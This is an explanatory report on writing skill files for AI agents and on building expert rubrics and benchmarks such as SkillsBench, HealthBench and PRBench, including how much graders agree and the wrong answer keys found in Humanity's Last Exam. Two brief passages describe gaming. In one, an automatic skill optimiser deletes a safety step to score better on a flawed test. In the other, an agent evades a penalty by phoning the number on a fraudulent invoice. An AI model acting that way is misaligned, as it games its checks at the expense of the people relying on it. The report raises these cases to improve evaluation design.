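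A hydrologist would know the flood method, but a careful reader of the Survey's guidance could also have written that file. The clerk's telephone call is different because no public document records it. *SkillsBench* therefore shows that a good written procedure can help an agent a great deal, but it provides little evidence about exceptions that experts know but haven't written down.

The benchmark's skill files are also better than the ones companies are likely to have. Li and colleagues scored public skill files for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. The average was 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the files in the benchmark.

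### Skills that improve automatically

Models write much better skills when they can test them. Skill∞, a method that Tao and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a template with no guidance about the task. An agent tries practice tasks with the current skill file, and a second agent reads the record of what went wrong. The second agent then writes one or two revised files, tries them out and sends them to an independent reviewer, also a model, which rejects any that make no real change or that the first agent never opens. The process repeats until the second agent decides to stop, after at most four revised files. A further round of the same process improves the second agent's own instructions.

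Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, using Codex with GPT-6 Luna and five attempts per task.

| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Human-curated | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media production (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
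| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| All 83 | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

The automatic method won overall by only 18 of 415 attempts, and 13 of those 18 came from the five mathematics tasks. Without those tasks, its lead would be 58.7% to 57.4%. In finance and cybersecurity, the automatic skills did no better than having no skill. The samples in these fields are also small, and the human lead in finance is only five attempts out of 45.

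The two kinds of skill also helped with different tasks. On 19 tasks that the agent couldn't solve either unaided or with human-curated skills, it passed 30.5% of the time with the automatic skills. On 13 tasks that it had solved only with human-curated skills, it passed 29.2% of the time with the automatic ones, about half as often as with the human ones. It would therefore make sense to start the automatic method from an expert's draft instead of an empty template, though Tao and colleagues didn't try this.

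Testing seems to account for most of the difference between these skills and the ones agents write unaided. In the same study, an agent using skills it had simply written for itself scored 42.9%, slightly worse than with no skill, as in the first version of *SkillsBench*.

### Where the feedback comes from

Skill∞ needs a program that can score each attempt, so Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it suits only fields where such scores are reliable. Mathematics and software often have reliable scores, but in much professional work, someone who knows what a good result looks like has to write the test first.

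In the invented example, an agent passes a test written only from the rule if it pays the invoice with new bank details. An agent following the skill file above would hold the invoice and fail. An automatic method would trace the failure to the instruction about the telephone call and probably delete it. With each round of such changes, the agent would do better on the test but act less like the clerk.

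If the clerk had written that test, the expected answer would be to hold the invoice, and the same method might produce the exception without anyone putting it in the skill file. The company would still need the clerk, but to write the tests instead of the instructions.

In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study skill generation without such feedback. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, has 187 tasks based on code repositories and long documents. Five methods, each run with six models, turned this material into skill files without seeing the tests. A separate model, MiniMax-2.5, then used the files.

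MiniMax-2.5 passed 23.4% of the document-based tasks with no skill and 21.4% to 25.0% with the generated skills, depending on the method. It passed 13.8% of the code-based tasks with no skill and 10.8% to 14.4% with the generated ones. The margin of error was about five points, so the skills made no clear difference. But good skills for these tasks did exist. While building the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had refined a reference skill for each task using feedback from its test cases, and kept only tasks that could be passed with it.

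When the documents held specialist knowledge instead of software documentation, 44% of the failures came from misapplying rules or losing track of the state of a case, and 37% came from wrong numbers or formulas. The models had the documents but often failed to turn the rules and limits in them into correct instructions. SkillGenBench has no human-written files for comparison, so it doesn't show whether an expert would have done better.

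### Handcrafted skills against model-written ones

Instruction files written by people are not always better than those written by a model. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks from six jobs in technology companies, such as data scientist and project manager. Each of 22 skills had a handcrafted version and a model-written version. Twelve of the 13 models scored higher overall with the model-written version. On average across the models, that version raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.7 percentage points, while the handcrafted version made almost no difference.

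The comparison put the handcrafted files at a disadvantage. The team had adapted them from public sources, and some were much narrower than the model's. The handcrafted file on SQL, a language for querying databases, explained only how to turn an unfamiliar database into structured data, while the model's file was a general reference covering many kinds of query. A broad file will do better when one skill has to serve many different tasks. A model had also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, which may have favoured knowledge that models already have. Each model answered in a single step without tools, so it couldn't look anything up or correct itself.

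The same study gives some support to improving a human draft. Belikova and colleagues had an AI agent revise the handcrafted files once, and scores rose by 3.7 to 6.7 points on the three models tested. But revision can also make a file too specialized. The team revised a skill for handling PDF files for project managers and, separately, for data scientists. Each version improved results for its intended job but worsened them for the other. A company should probably write its invoice file for its own accounts office and be wary of reusing it for the team that handles travel expenses.

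*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a small security study, found no significant benefit from written guidance. It reanalysed 180 attempts at 15 challenges, in which an agent received one of four amounts of guidance. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of attempts with the least guidance and 86.7% with the most. This difference of 8.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of −6.8 to +24.6, and a test across all four conditions gave a p-value of 0.71, so chance could easily explain the results. The interval also includes the average gain in *SkillsBench*, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The high success rate with the least guidance also left little room for improvement.

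### Common faults

Curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 *SkillsBench* tasks, by up to 7.4 points. A company can check for the same harm by running its own cases with and without the skill file.

| Fault | How it shows | In the invented invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule without exceptions | People keep overriding the agent for the same reason | Clerks approve every freight surcharge by hand |
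| Too much detail | The agent works slowly on easy cases, or does no better than without the file | It reads a supplier's full history before paying $40 |
| Contradictions | The same case gets different answers on different days | One line says to hold new accounts, another to pay every matching invoice the same day |
| Outdated steps | Errors begin suddenly although nobody has edited the file | The agent looks for telephone numbers in a system that the company has replaced |

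Overrides reveal only some missing exceptions, since nobody overrides a fraudulent payment that looks correct.

A related fault is not saying when to skip a procedure. Li and colleagues found that harmful skills often prescribed one elaborate method, which led agents away from a simpler one that would have worked. They suggest stating where a method doesn't apply and giving a simple alternative.

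The shorter half of the benchmark's skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, the longer ones by 14.5, and the very longest by 0.7. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only five tasks, which may have been unusual. Experts tend to add detail when they review a draft, because each addition seems harmless. Before adding a detail, it helps to ask whether the agent would get the case wrong without it.

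Contradictions often arise when several people add to a file, or when several files cover the same job. Li and colleagues found that tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. They suggest conflicting guidance as one possible cause but didn't measure it. If two clerks really handle a case differently, the author of the instructions shouldn't quietly pick one version, because the company may never have decided how to handle it.

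Someone also has to maintain the skill files. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, consider expert-written skills precise but slow to write and maintain, and warn that a skill can break when something it depends on changes. Maintenance is easier when the file gives the reasons for its instructions. If the invented company's bank began checking that the name on each account matched the supplier's, whoever edits the file could see the purpose of the telephone call and ask a clerk whether the bank's check is good enough to replace it.

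## Writing tasks and rubrics with experts

A skill file can tell an agent to hold an invoice with new bank details, but the company still needs a test of whether the agent does so. Experts and evaluators can write one in seven steps:

1. Choose real tasks.
2. Collect the files that a professional would have had.
3. Write criteria before anyone sees an agent's output.
4. Revise the criteria after reading several outputs.
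5. Give each criterion a weight.
6. Ask a second expert to try to break the rubric.
7. Score some work that the experts already know to be good or bad.

### Choosing tasks and collecting files

The best source of tasks is the experts' own recent work. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial questions written by 182 professionals. The team asked for questions that the professionals or their clients would care about, and discouraged exam-style questions.

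Real work is mostly routine, so a random sample will contain few exceptions. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,346 tasks from professionals in seven fields and deliberately favored typical tasks over edge cases. That is reasonable for comparing general models, but in the invented invoice example it would leave out most of what the clerks know that isn't in the manual. The clerks could instead pick 30 ordinary invoices from last year and add every odd one they remember.

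The agent should get everything the clerk could see, including the supplier file with the old bank details. Without that file, it can't know that the account changed. But the files mustn't reveal the answer, so a clerk's note that reads "rang supplier, account is fake" would have to be removed. For *InclusionMed*, a comparison of medical benchmarks, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned 312 published hospital cases into a test of diagnosis. They left out the final diagnosis and the pathology findings, and removed any wording that disclosed the answer.

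### Writing and revising the criteria

PRBench's rules for criteria are a good starting point. Each criterion should be something a grader can mark true or false, cover one thing, and include all the information the grader needs. "The response cites the right law" breaks the last rule, because the grader would have to know which law is right.

For XpertBench, experts also wrote a reference answer for each task. A model drafted a rubric from the task and the answer, and experts rewrote the draft. This saves time, but experts should probably list their own exceptions before reading the draft, as they would before reading an agent's output.

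Next, the expert reads several outputs and adds the faults she didn't predict. At OpenAI, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. An accounts office could start with ten responses. The expert should write down her reason for each change, because criteria drift can lower a standard as well as improve it.

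### Weights and the scoring formula

PRBench's experts first chose one of six severity levels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a number within that level's range. A critically important criterion is worth 8 to 10 points, and a slightly important one is worth 1 to 3. Choosing the level first probably makes the weights more consistent, since it's easier to say that a mistake is critical than to choose between 7 and 8.

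Many rubrics use the same formula:

Score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum positive points

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests agents that search the medical literature. Its scores can't fall below zero, and penalties don't count towards the maximum score.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to pay a $10,000 invoice with new bank details, and to write a note for the file. Agent A pays the invoice, while Agent B holds it for a phone call but doesn't mention the delivery.

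| Criterion (invented) | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note says that the invoice is within 2% of the purchase order | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| The note says that the warehouse received the goods | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| The note gives the invoice number and the amount | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| The agent pays an account that nobody has confirmed by telephone | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Score | | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

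Without the last criterion, Agent A scores 10 out of 10 for an unsafe decision, and Agent B still scores 6. A company comparing the two would choose Agent A, which may have just paid a thief. The company couldn't tell from the totals that a criterion was missing, because the maximum is 10 points with or without it.

It also matters that this criterion is a penalty. If the clerk had written it as a 10-point reward for holding the invoice, Agent A would get 10 points out of 20, and 50% looks mediocre rather than dangerous. Even with the penalty, averages can hide the danger, because an agent that handles 19 invoices perfectly and pays one thief averages 95%. The company should therefore count unsafe payments separately.

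Experts may get weights wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 simulate a panel of five experts, then compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the panel's view of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. Models often miss what experts consider important, so in some of those ten cases the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been right.

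### Trying to break the rubric

The second expert should look for bad work that would score well and good work that would score badly. In the invented example, another clerk might point out that the penalty doesn't specify which number to call, so the agent could avoid it by calling the number on a fraudulent invoice. The criterion should require calling a number that was on file before the change.

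This is harder than approving a list. At the end of PRBench's data collection, independent experts checked the rubrics and agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. That supports the criteria on the list, but is little evidence about whether any were missing. A reviewer could agree with all three positive criteria in the invoice rubric and never notice that the one about bank details was missing.

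Models aren't yet a good substitute for the second expert. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the fault in each, or report that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The faults a model reports may still be useful as suggestions, provided an expert decides which to accept.

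An empty answer is the simplest piece of work of known quality. Gumus gave a model judge an empty answer to each of 30 questions. On 14 of them, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing to answer. Gumus then reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

The same test exposes a fault in a sample law rubric that Liu and colleagues published. XpertBench has no penalties, so the rubric awards points for avoiding mistakes. The rubric has 13 criteria worth 7 points each, and three of them describe errors the answer must not make. An empty answer makes no errors, so a judge that applied the rubric literally would give it 21 of the 91 points, or 23%.

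After scoring the empty answer, the team can score a good piece of work, a bad one, and a good one that takes an unusual approach. If work that experts admire gets a low score, the team should suspect the rubric first.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and PRBench and EvidenceAgentBench borrowed its scoring method. HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each conversation ends with a user's question, which a model has to answer.

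Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, averaging about ten criteria each and 48,562 in all. The criteria's weights run from −10 to +10, with penalties for replies that could mislead the user. TechRound reports that a grader based on GPT-4.1 applied the criteria. Physicians don't always agree on whether a reply meets a criterion, so no grader, human or model, can be perfectly reliable.

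OpenAI also made a smaller consensus set, keeping a criterion for a conversation only if most of the physicians who considered it agreed it was appropriate there. This reduces the influence of one physician's preferences but makes the test easier. In a chart of seven models from 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% to 67.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% to 96.5% on the consensus set. The criteria that physicians readily agreed on were evidently mostly ones that models already met. A consensus set is therefore useful for catching serious lapses but poor at showing which of two decent models is better.

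Those scores are now out of date. Nie and colleagues ran HealthBench on eight current models, from leading ones to much smaller ones, and dropped it from their index because the scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The team also dropped three other medical tests on which the best models all scored close to full marks, but this wasn't the case on HealthBench. Perhaps some of the criteria that models still miss require things that sensible answers leave out, but the study didn't examine this.

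### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, says that many of the benchmark's tasks come from physicians using ChatGPT in their ordinary clinical, academic and research work. About a third come from deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

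Each task went through three phases. One physician had the conversation with the model and wrote the rubric. Another reviewed the task for realism and difficulty and checked the rubric's quality. A final round resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the medical content was correct. At least three physicians judged every task. The 190 physicians kept 525 of 15,079 candidates, or about one in 29.

The new benchmark also penalises length. An answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses nearly 9 points. The penalty seems about right. When OpenAI told GPT-5.4 to write more, its answers grew by about 1,300 characters and gained 3.9 points before the penalty, which is close to the 3.8 points deducted for 1,300 extra characters.

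OpenAI asked physicians to do the same tasks within their own specialties, with no time limit and no AI. They scored 42.7 on consultations, 56.3 on research and 32.1 on writing and documentation. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 51.0, 67.0 and 64.1. The model's lead is impressive because OpenAI had favoured tasks that were difficult for its own models, which should have lowered the model's scores more than the physicians'. But it's odd that specialists with unlimited time earned only about a third of the points for writing. The rubrics may reward a thoroughness that doctors consider unnecessary in a clinical note.

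Nie and colleagues kept HealthBench Professional in their index and published results for ten current models, broken down by type of expertise. The table shows three of the models.

| Type of expertise | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Medical understanding | 63.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
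| Evidence-based medicine | 62.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

The ten models scored between 21.0 and 62.5 on safety and ethics, so this benchmark does separate current models. They did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, which the dietitians in Szymanski's study had also cared about. The median pass rate on those criteria was 66.1%.

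### How many criteria, and of what kind

| Benchmark | Criteria per task | Who drafts them | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | About 10 | Physicians | Yes |
| PRBench | 10 to 30, with an average of 18 | Lawyers and finance professionals | Yes |
| XpertBench | 17 on average | A model, then experts rewrite them | No |
| EvidenceAgentBench | Up to 13 | One researcher, from a template | Yes |
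| PhysAssistBench | 3 to 6 | A model | One check for dangerous advice, where safety is at stake |

Liu and colleagues say that most XpertBench tasks have 15 to 40 checks, but the average is near the bottom of that range. Their sample finance rubric has only 12 checks, and their sample law rubric has 13.

A long rubric shows where a piece of work fell short, but each criterion has little effect on the score. With 17 equally weighted criteria, a response that fails one loses 6% of the score. Aich and colleagues measured how much of its score a response could keep after failing one criterion that their simulated panel considered essential. The worst case for each rubric averaged 95%.

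A stricter method is to count a task as passed only if the agent's work meets every criterion. PhysicianBench, another test in the index by Nie and colleagues, does this for agents that work with simulated medical records. It has 100 cases with 670 checks in total. Ten leading models passed 86% of the checks but completed only half of the cases. The share of checks passed is more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, and the share of cases completed is more useful to a hospital deciding whether the agent can work unsupervised.

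A criterion can apply to one task or to many. XpertBench's finance rubric requires an answer to put Lockheed Martin's ratio of new orders to sales at about 1.16, within 2%. Anyone can grade that, but an expert has to write new criteria for the next company. Gumus instead filled in one template for 65 medical questions, which took far less effort, though physicians hadn't finished reviewing the results. In the invented invoice example, the penalty for paying an unconfirmed account could apply to every task, while the criterion about explaining a $450 freight surcharge applies to only one.

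Evaluators also have to choose between checking the result and checking how the agent reached it. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which introduces PhysAssistBench, uses a model to write its rubrics and instructs it to describe outcomes, never tool calls or steps in the process. If the right conclusion is debatable, however, the criterion should check the reasoning. PRBench's finance rubrics go further and award points for transparency, because a client or an auditor may need to follow the agent's work.

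Checking results is usually fairer than checking steps, since good professionals work in different ways. But it fails when a dangerous process usually turns out well. For example, most suppliers who announce a new bank account really have one, so an agent that never asked for a phone call to confirm the change would usually pay the right company. Only a criterion that checks for the call would catch the problem before the first fraud.

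### How bad criteria show

| Fault | How it shows | Invented criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Two graders disagree about the same note | "The note deals with the surcharge appropriately" | "The note says that freight explains the extra $450" |
| Two demands in one | Graders can't mark a note that meets half of it | "The note gives the amount and the delivery date" | Split it in two |
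| Double counting | One mistake loses points on several lines | "The amounts agree" beside "The invoice is within 2% of the order" | Delete one |
| Rewarding length | Padding a note raises its score | "The note discusses the supplier's history" | "The note says when the bank details last changed" |
| Demanding what the task never asked for | Good work loses the same points every time | "The note suggests better payment terms" | Delete it, or ask for it in the task |

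Published rubrics contain some of these faults too. One of XpertBench's finance criteria requires the answer to say that Northrop Grumman turns profit into cash more efficiently and to relate this to better management of working capital. A grader has no clear way to mark an answer that makes the comparison correctly but gives a different reason.

Double counting is hard to spot in a long rubric because the repeated criteria use different words. XpertBench's sample genetics task has 30 criteria worth 270 points. Five of them, worth 50 points in total, largely restate the fact that a chemical mark on the DNA stops a certain enzyme from cutting it. A student who didn't know this would lose almost a fifth of the marks. If the fact deserves 50 points, giving them all to one criterion would make that choice visible.

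A rubric is likely to reward length if most of its criteria give points for mentioning something and none penalises irrelevant material. PRBench's experts could subtract points for irrelevance, such as discussing a section of the tax code that didn't apply. Three of the models Akyürek and colleagues tested wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best ones, and none of them ranked first. A team can check its rubric by adding three paragraphs of harmless filler to a good answer and scoring it again.

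XpertBench also has an extreme example of a rubric that demands things the task never asked for. One of its sample education tasks is to write a screenplay in which Confucius and Socrates debate life and death, but the rubric printed beneath it is for a lesson on reading digital clocks and requires a mnemonic, homework and an interactive game. This is almost certainly a mix-up in the appendix, since the same screenplay task appears again under humanities. A model judge could still apply the rubric as written and give an excellent script almost no points.

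In milder cases, which look more sensible, an expert may add a criterion for something she would have liked to see, forgetting that nobody asked the agent for it. Scoring her own past work with the rubric should reveal this. If the clerk's notes from last year never suggested better payment terms, the agent shouldn't lose points for not suggesting them either.

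## Checking whether experts agree, and whether they are right

Graders can reach different verdicts even when a second expert has looked for flaws in their rubric and found none. A team can measure this by having several experts score the same work independently and calculating how often they agree, which is called inter-rater agreement. This rate shows how far to trust one expert's verdict, but not whether the verdict is right, because experts can share a mistake.

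### Measuring agreement

OpenAI's HealthBench has unusually good data on expert agreement, because physicians also checked whether models' responses met 34 of its criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

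That sounds better than it is. The physicians gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random in that proportion would often agree. Both would say "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of cases and "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%, which makes 64.6% in total. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

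κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of 0.28, which counted as "questionable".

HealthBench's physicians agreed least about failures. They marked 23% of criteria as not met. If two physicians disagreed on 22.5% of verdicts, and half of those verdicts were "not met", then about 11 points of the 23% were disputed, and a second physician would confirm a reported failure only about half the time.

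The kappa of 0.36 is approximate because it uses one rate of "met" verdicts for all 186 physicians instead of each physician's own rate. It also doesn't account for the few cases with three to five graders, who have more chances to disagree than two. Both simplifications probably make the estimate slightly too low.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. With the same 77.5% agreement but an even mix of "met" and "not met", kappa would be 0.55. High raw agreement is least informative when one verdict is rare, as it would be in the invented invoice example. Suppose two clerks review the same 100 invoices and each holds five.

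| Invented example | Clerk B pays | Clerk B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk A pays | 91 | 4 |
| Clerk A holds | 4 | 1 |

The clerks agree on 92% of the invoices, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. Of the nine invoices that at least one clerk wanted to hold, the clerks agreed on only one. The company should discuss the other eight with them before it writes any test about holding payments.

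### What makes physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from different sources. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case.

Only part of that 81.8% is disagreement. Verdicts also vary when one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, even if every grader agrees about both. The kappa gives a rough way to separate disagreement from these real differences between cases. A value of 0.36 implies that the graders of a case share about 36% of the variation. The criterion explains 16 of those 36 points, which leaves about 20 for real differences between cases. The other 60 or so points of the 81.8% must then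 come from how a particular physician reacted to a particular case, or from inconsistency.

Replacing the physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also agreed no better on cases in their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

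Missing information had a much clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Physicians can apparently agree that a response handles an open medical question well, but they agree less often when they have to guess the patient's age or what the question meant.

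This explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but if fixing the unclear conversations lowered their disagreement rate to 13.2%, the rate across all three groups would fall from 19% to 13%. That is the best case, because unclear conversations may also differ from clear ones in other ways.

A team should therefore supply the missing context before hiring more raters. In the invented example, two clerks might disagree about a freight surcharge because the purchase order's freight terms aren't in the file. A third clerk would also have to guess, but adding the terms might settle the disagreement in a minute.

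Sometimes a task omits information deliberately, to test whether the agent asks for it. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking context, at 30.0%. For such a task, the team should leave the information out and state in the criterion which question the agent must ask.

More raters do help show which expert holds an unusual view. In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases there were exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is a tie. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't separate differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in one physician's grading. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at a borderline type of abnormality repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A team can check for such inconsistency with little effort by mixing ten of each expert's old cases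 into their new ones a few weeks later.

### Agreement in other professional work

On GDPval, two experts comparing the same two pieces of work agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The experts' 71% is lower than HealthBench's 77.5%, but the agreement expected by chance is also lower on GDPval. If wins and losses were about even and ties were rare, experts would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.42, slightly higher than on HealthBench.

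The automatic grader may have more room to improve than the five-point gap between it and a person suggests, because a grader could in principle do better than 71%. Suppose each expert takes the majority view 82% of the time. Two experts will then agree in about 0.82² + 0.18² = 71% of comparisons, while a grader that always gave the majority view would agree with each of them 82% of the time. The 82% figure is the most optimistic case, since it assumes that all comparisons are equally hard.

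Lawyers may agree less. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge a model's work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had told the model to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When the lawyers compared two pieces of work, they agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time.

This result can't be compared directly with GDPval's 71%, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with a single colleague. The lawyers preferred the piece that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, two random lawyers would agree only about 56% of the time. But the researchers deliberately kept the pieces close in quality, and the lawyers usually saw different versions of them, so lawyers might agree more often on ordinary legal work.

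The lawyers also scored work against rubrics that other legal experts had written, and the results were worse. The supposedly better piece scored higher only 54.2% of the time, and scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes, against 1.9 for a comparison. The two pieces received the same score on about three-quarters of the criteria.

A piece counted as "better" here only because its instructions had asked for better work, and the better pieces also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues ran further comparisons in which the weaker piece was the longer one, and estimated that length could account for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance. Longer legal work may be more thorough, but the rubrics may also have been right to give no credit for extra pages, so it seems too early to give up on them. Comparisons seem a good way to choose quickly between two agents, but a developer who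 needs to know what to fix still needs criteria.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to settle disagreements before testing began when they built *NPCBench*, a medical benchmark on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. Specialists in oncology, pathology and radiology reviewed the questions, and every reference decision needed support from guidelines or expert consensus. The team also fixed what evidence was available at each decision, which should prevent much of the guessing that divided HealthBench's physicians.

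Even a question that passes such a review can overstate a model's ability. On 71 questions that physicians had audited, removing the multiple-choice options lowered three models' accuracy by 7.0 to 15.5 points. The audited answers were correct, but the options had helped the models find some of them.

Physicians also checked the model judges that scored NPCBench's consultations, and the judges' mistakes were lopsided. Such a judge might mostly miss faults that physicians see, or mostly report faults that they don't. A single agreement rate would hide this imbalance for the same reason that the 92% figure hid the clerks' dispute, so a team should count missed faults and false alarms separately.

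### Wrong answers in expert-written keys

None of these statistics would reveal an error in an answer key that one expert wrote and nobody else worked through. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known test with this problem. It has 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. Each question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it.

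In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

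HLE's organisers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how each defined a disputed answer.

Hasty reviewing is part of the explanation, but keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the proportion with wrong answer keys. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so the question is kept. The table shows the effect on 1,000 hypothetical questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, assuming that models never give the same wrong answer as the key.

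| Sound questions that models get right | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of the test that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

As models improve, this filter increasingly selects for experts' mistakes. Any company that pays experts to write tasks its model can't do has the same problem, and should spend more on checking those tasks as the model improves.

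For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as written, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. For each repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts settled on a final version that changed the original as little as possible. The corrections raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had been faulty.

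Auditors can make mistakes too. One HLE question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of the draft to expect the second model to accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who had run the check on real hardware might defend the original answer, and the change may have removed the sort of practical knowledge that makes experts worth consulting.

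In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that drew on public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only four of 152 apparent errors. Many of the rest were grading failures. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18.

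The audit raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on HLE's physics questions from 47.3% to 78.7%. That rise is harder to interpret because the physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed in earlier runs, as they did on three of the other five benchmarks. They would have missed any wrong answer key that the model happened to match. The audit also cut the set from 202 questions to 116. The model's original score equals about 96 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116, so dropping questions it failed could explain the whole increase.

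The exclusions may all have been justified, but checking a random sample of the model's passes would have made the audit fairer. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, provides better evidence because the physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one. The same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

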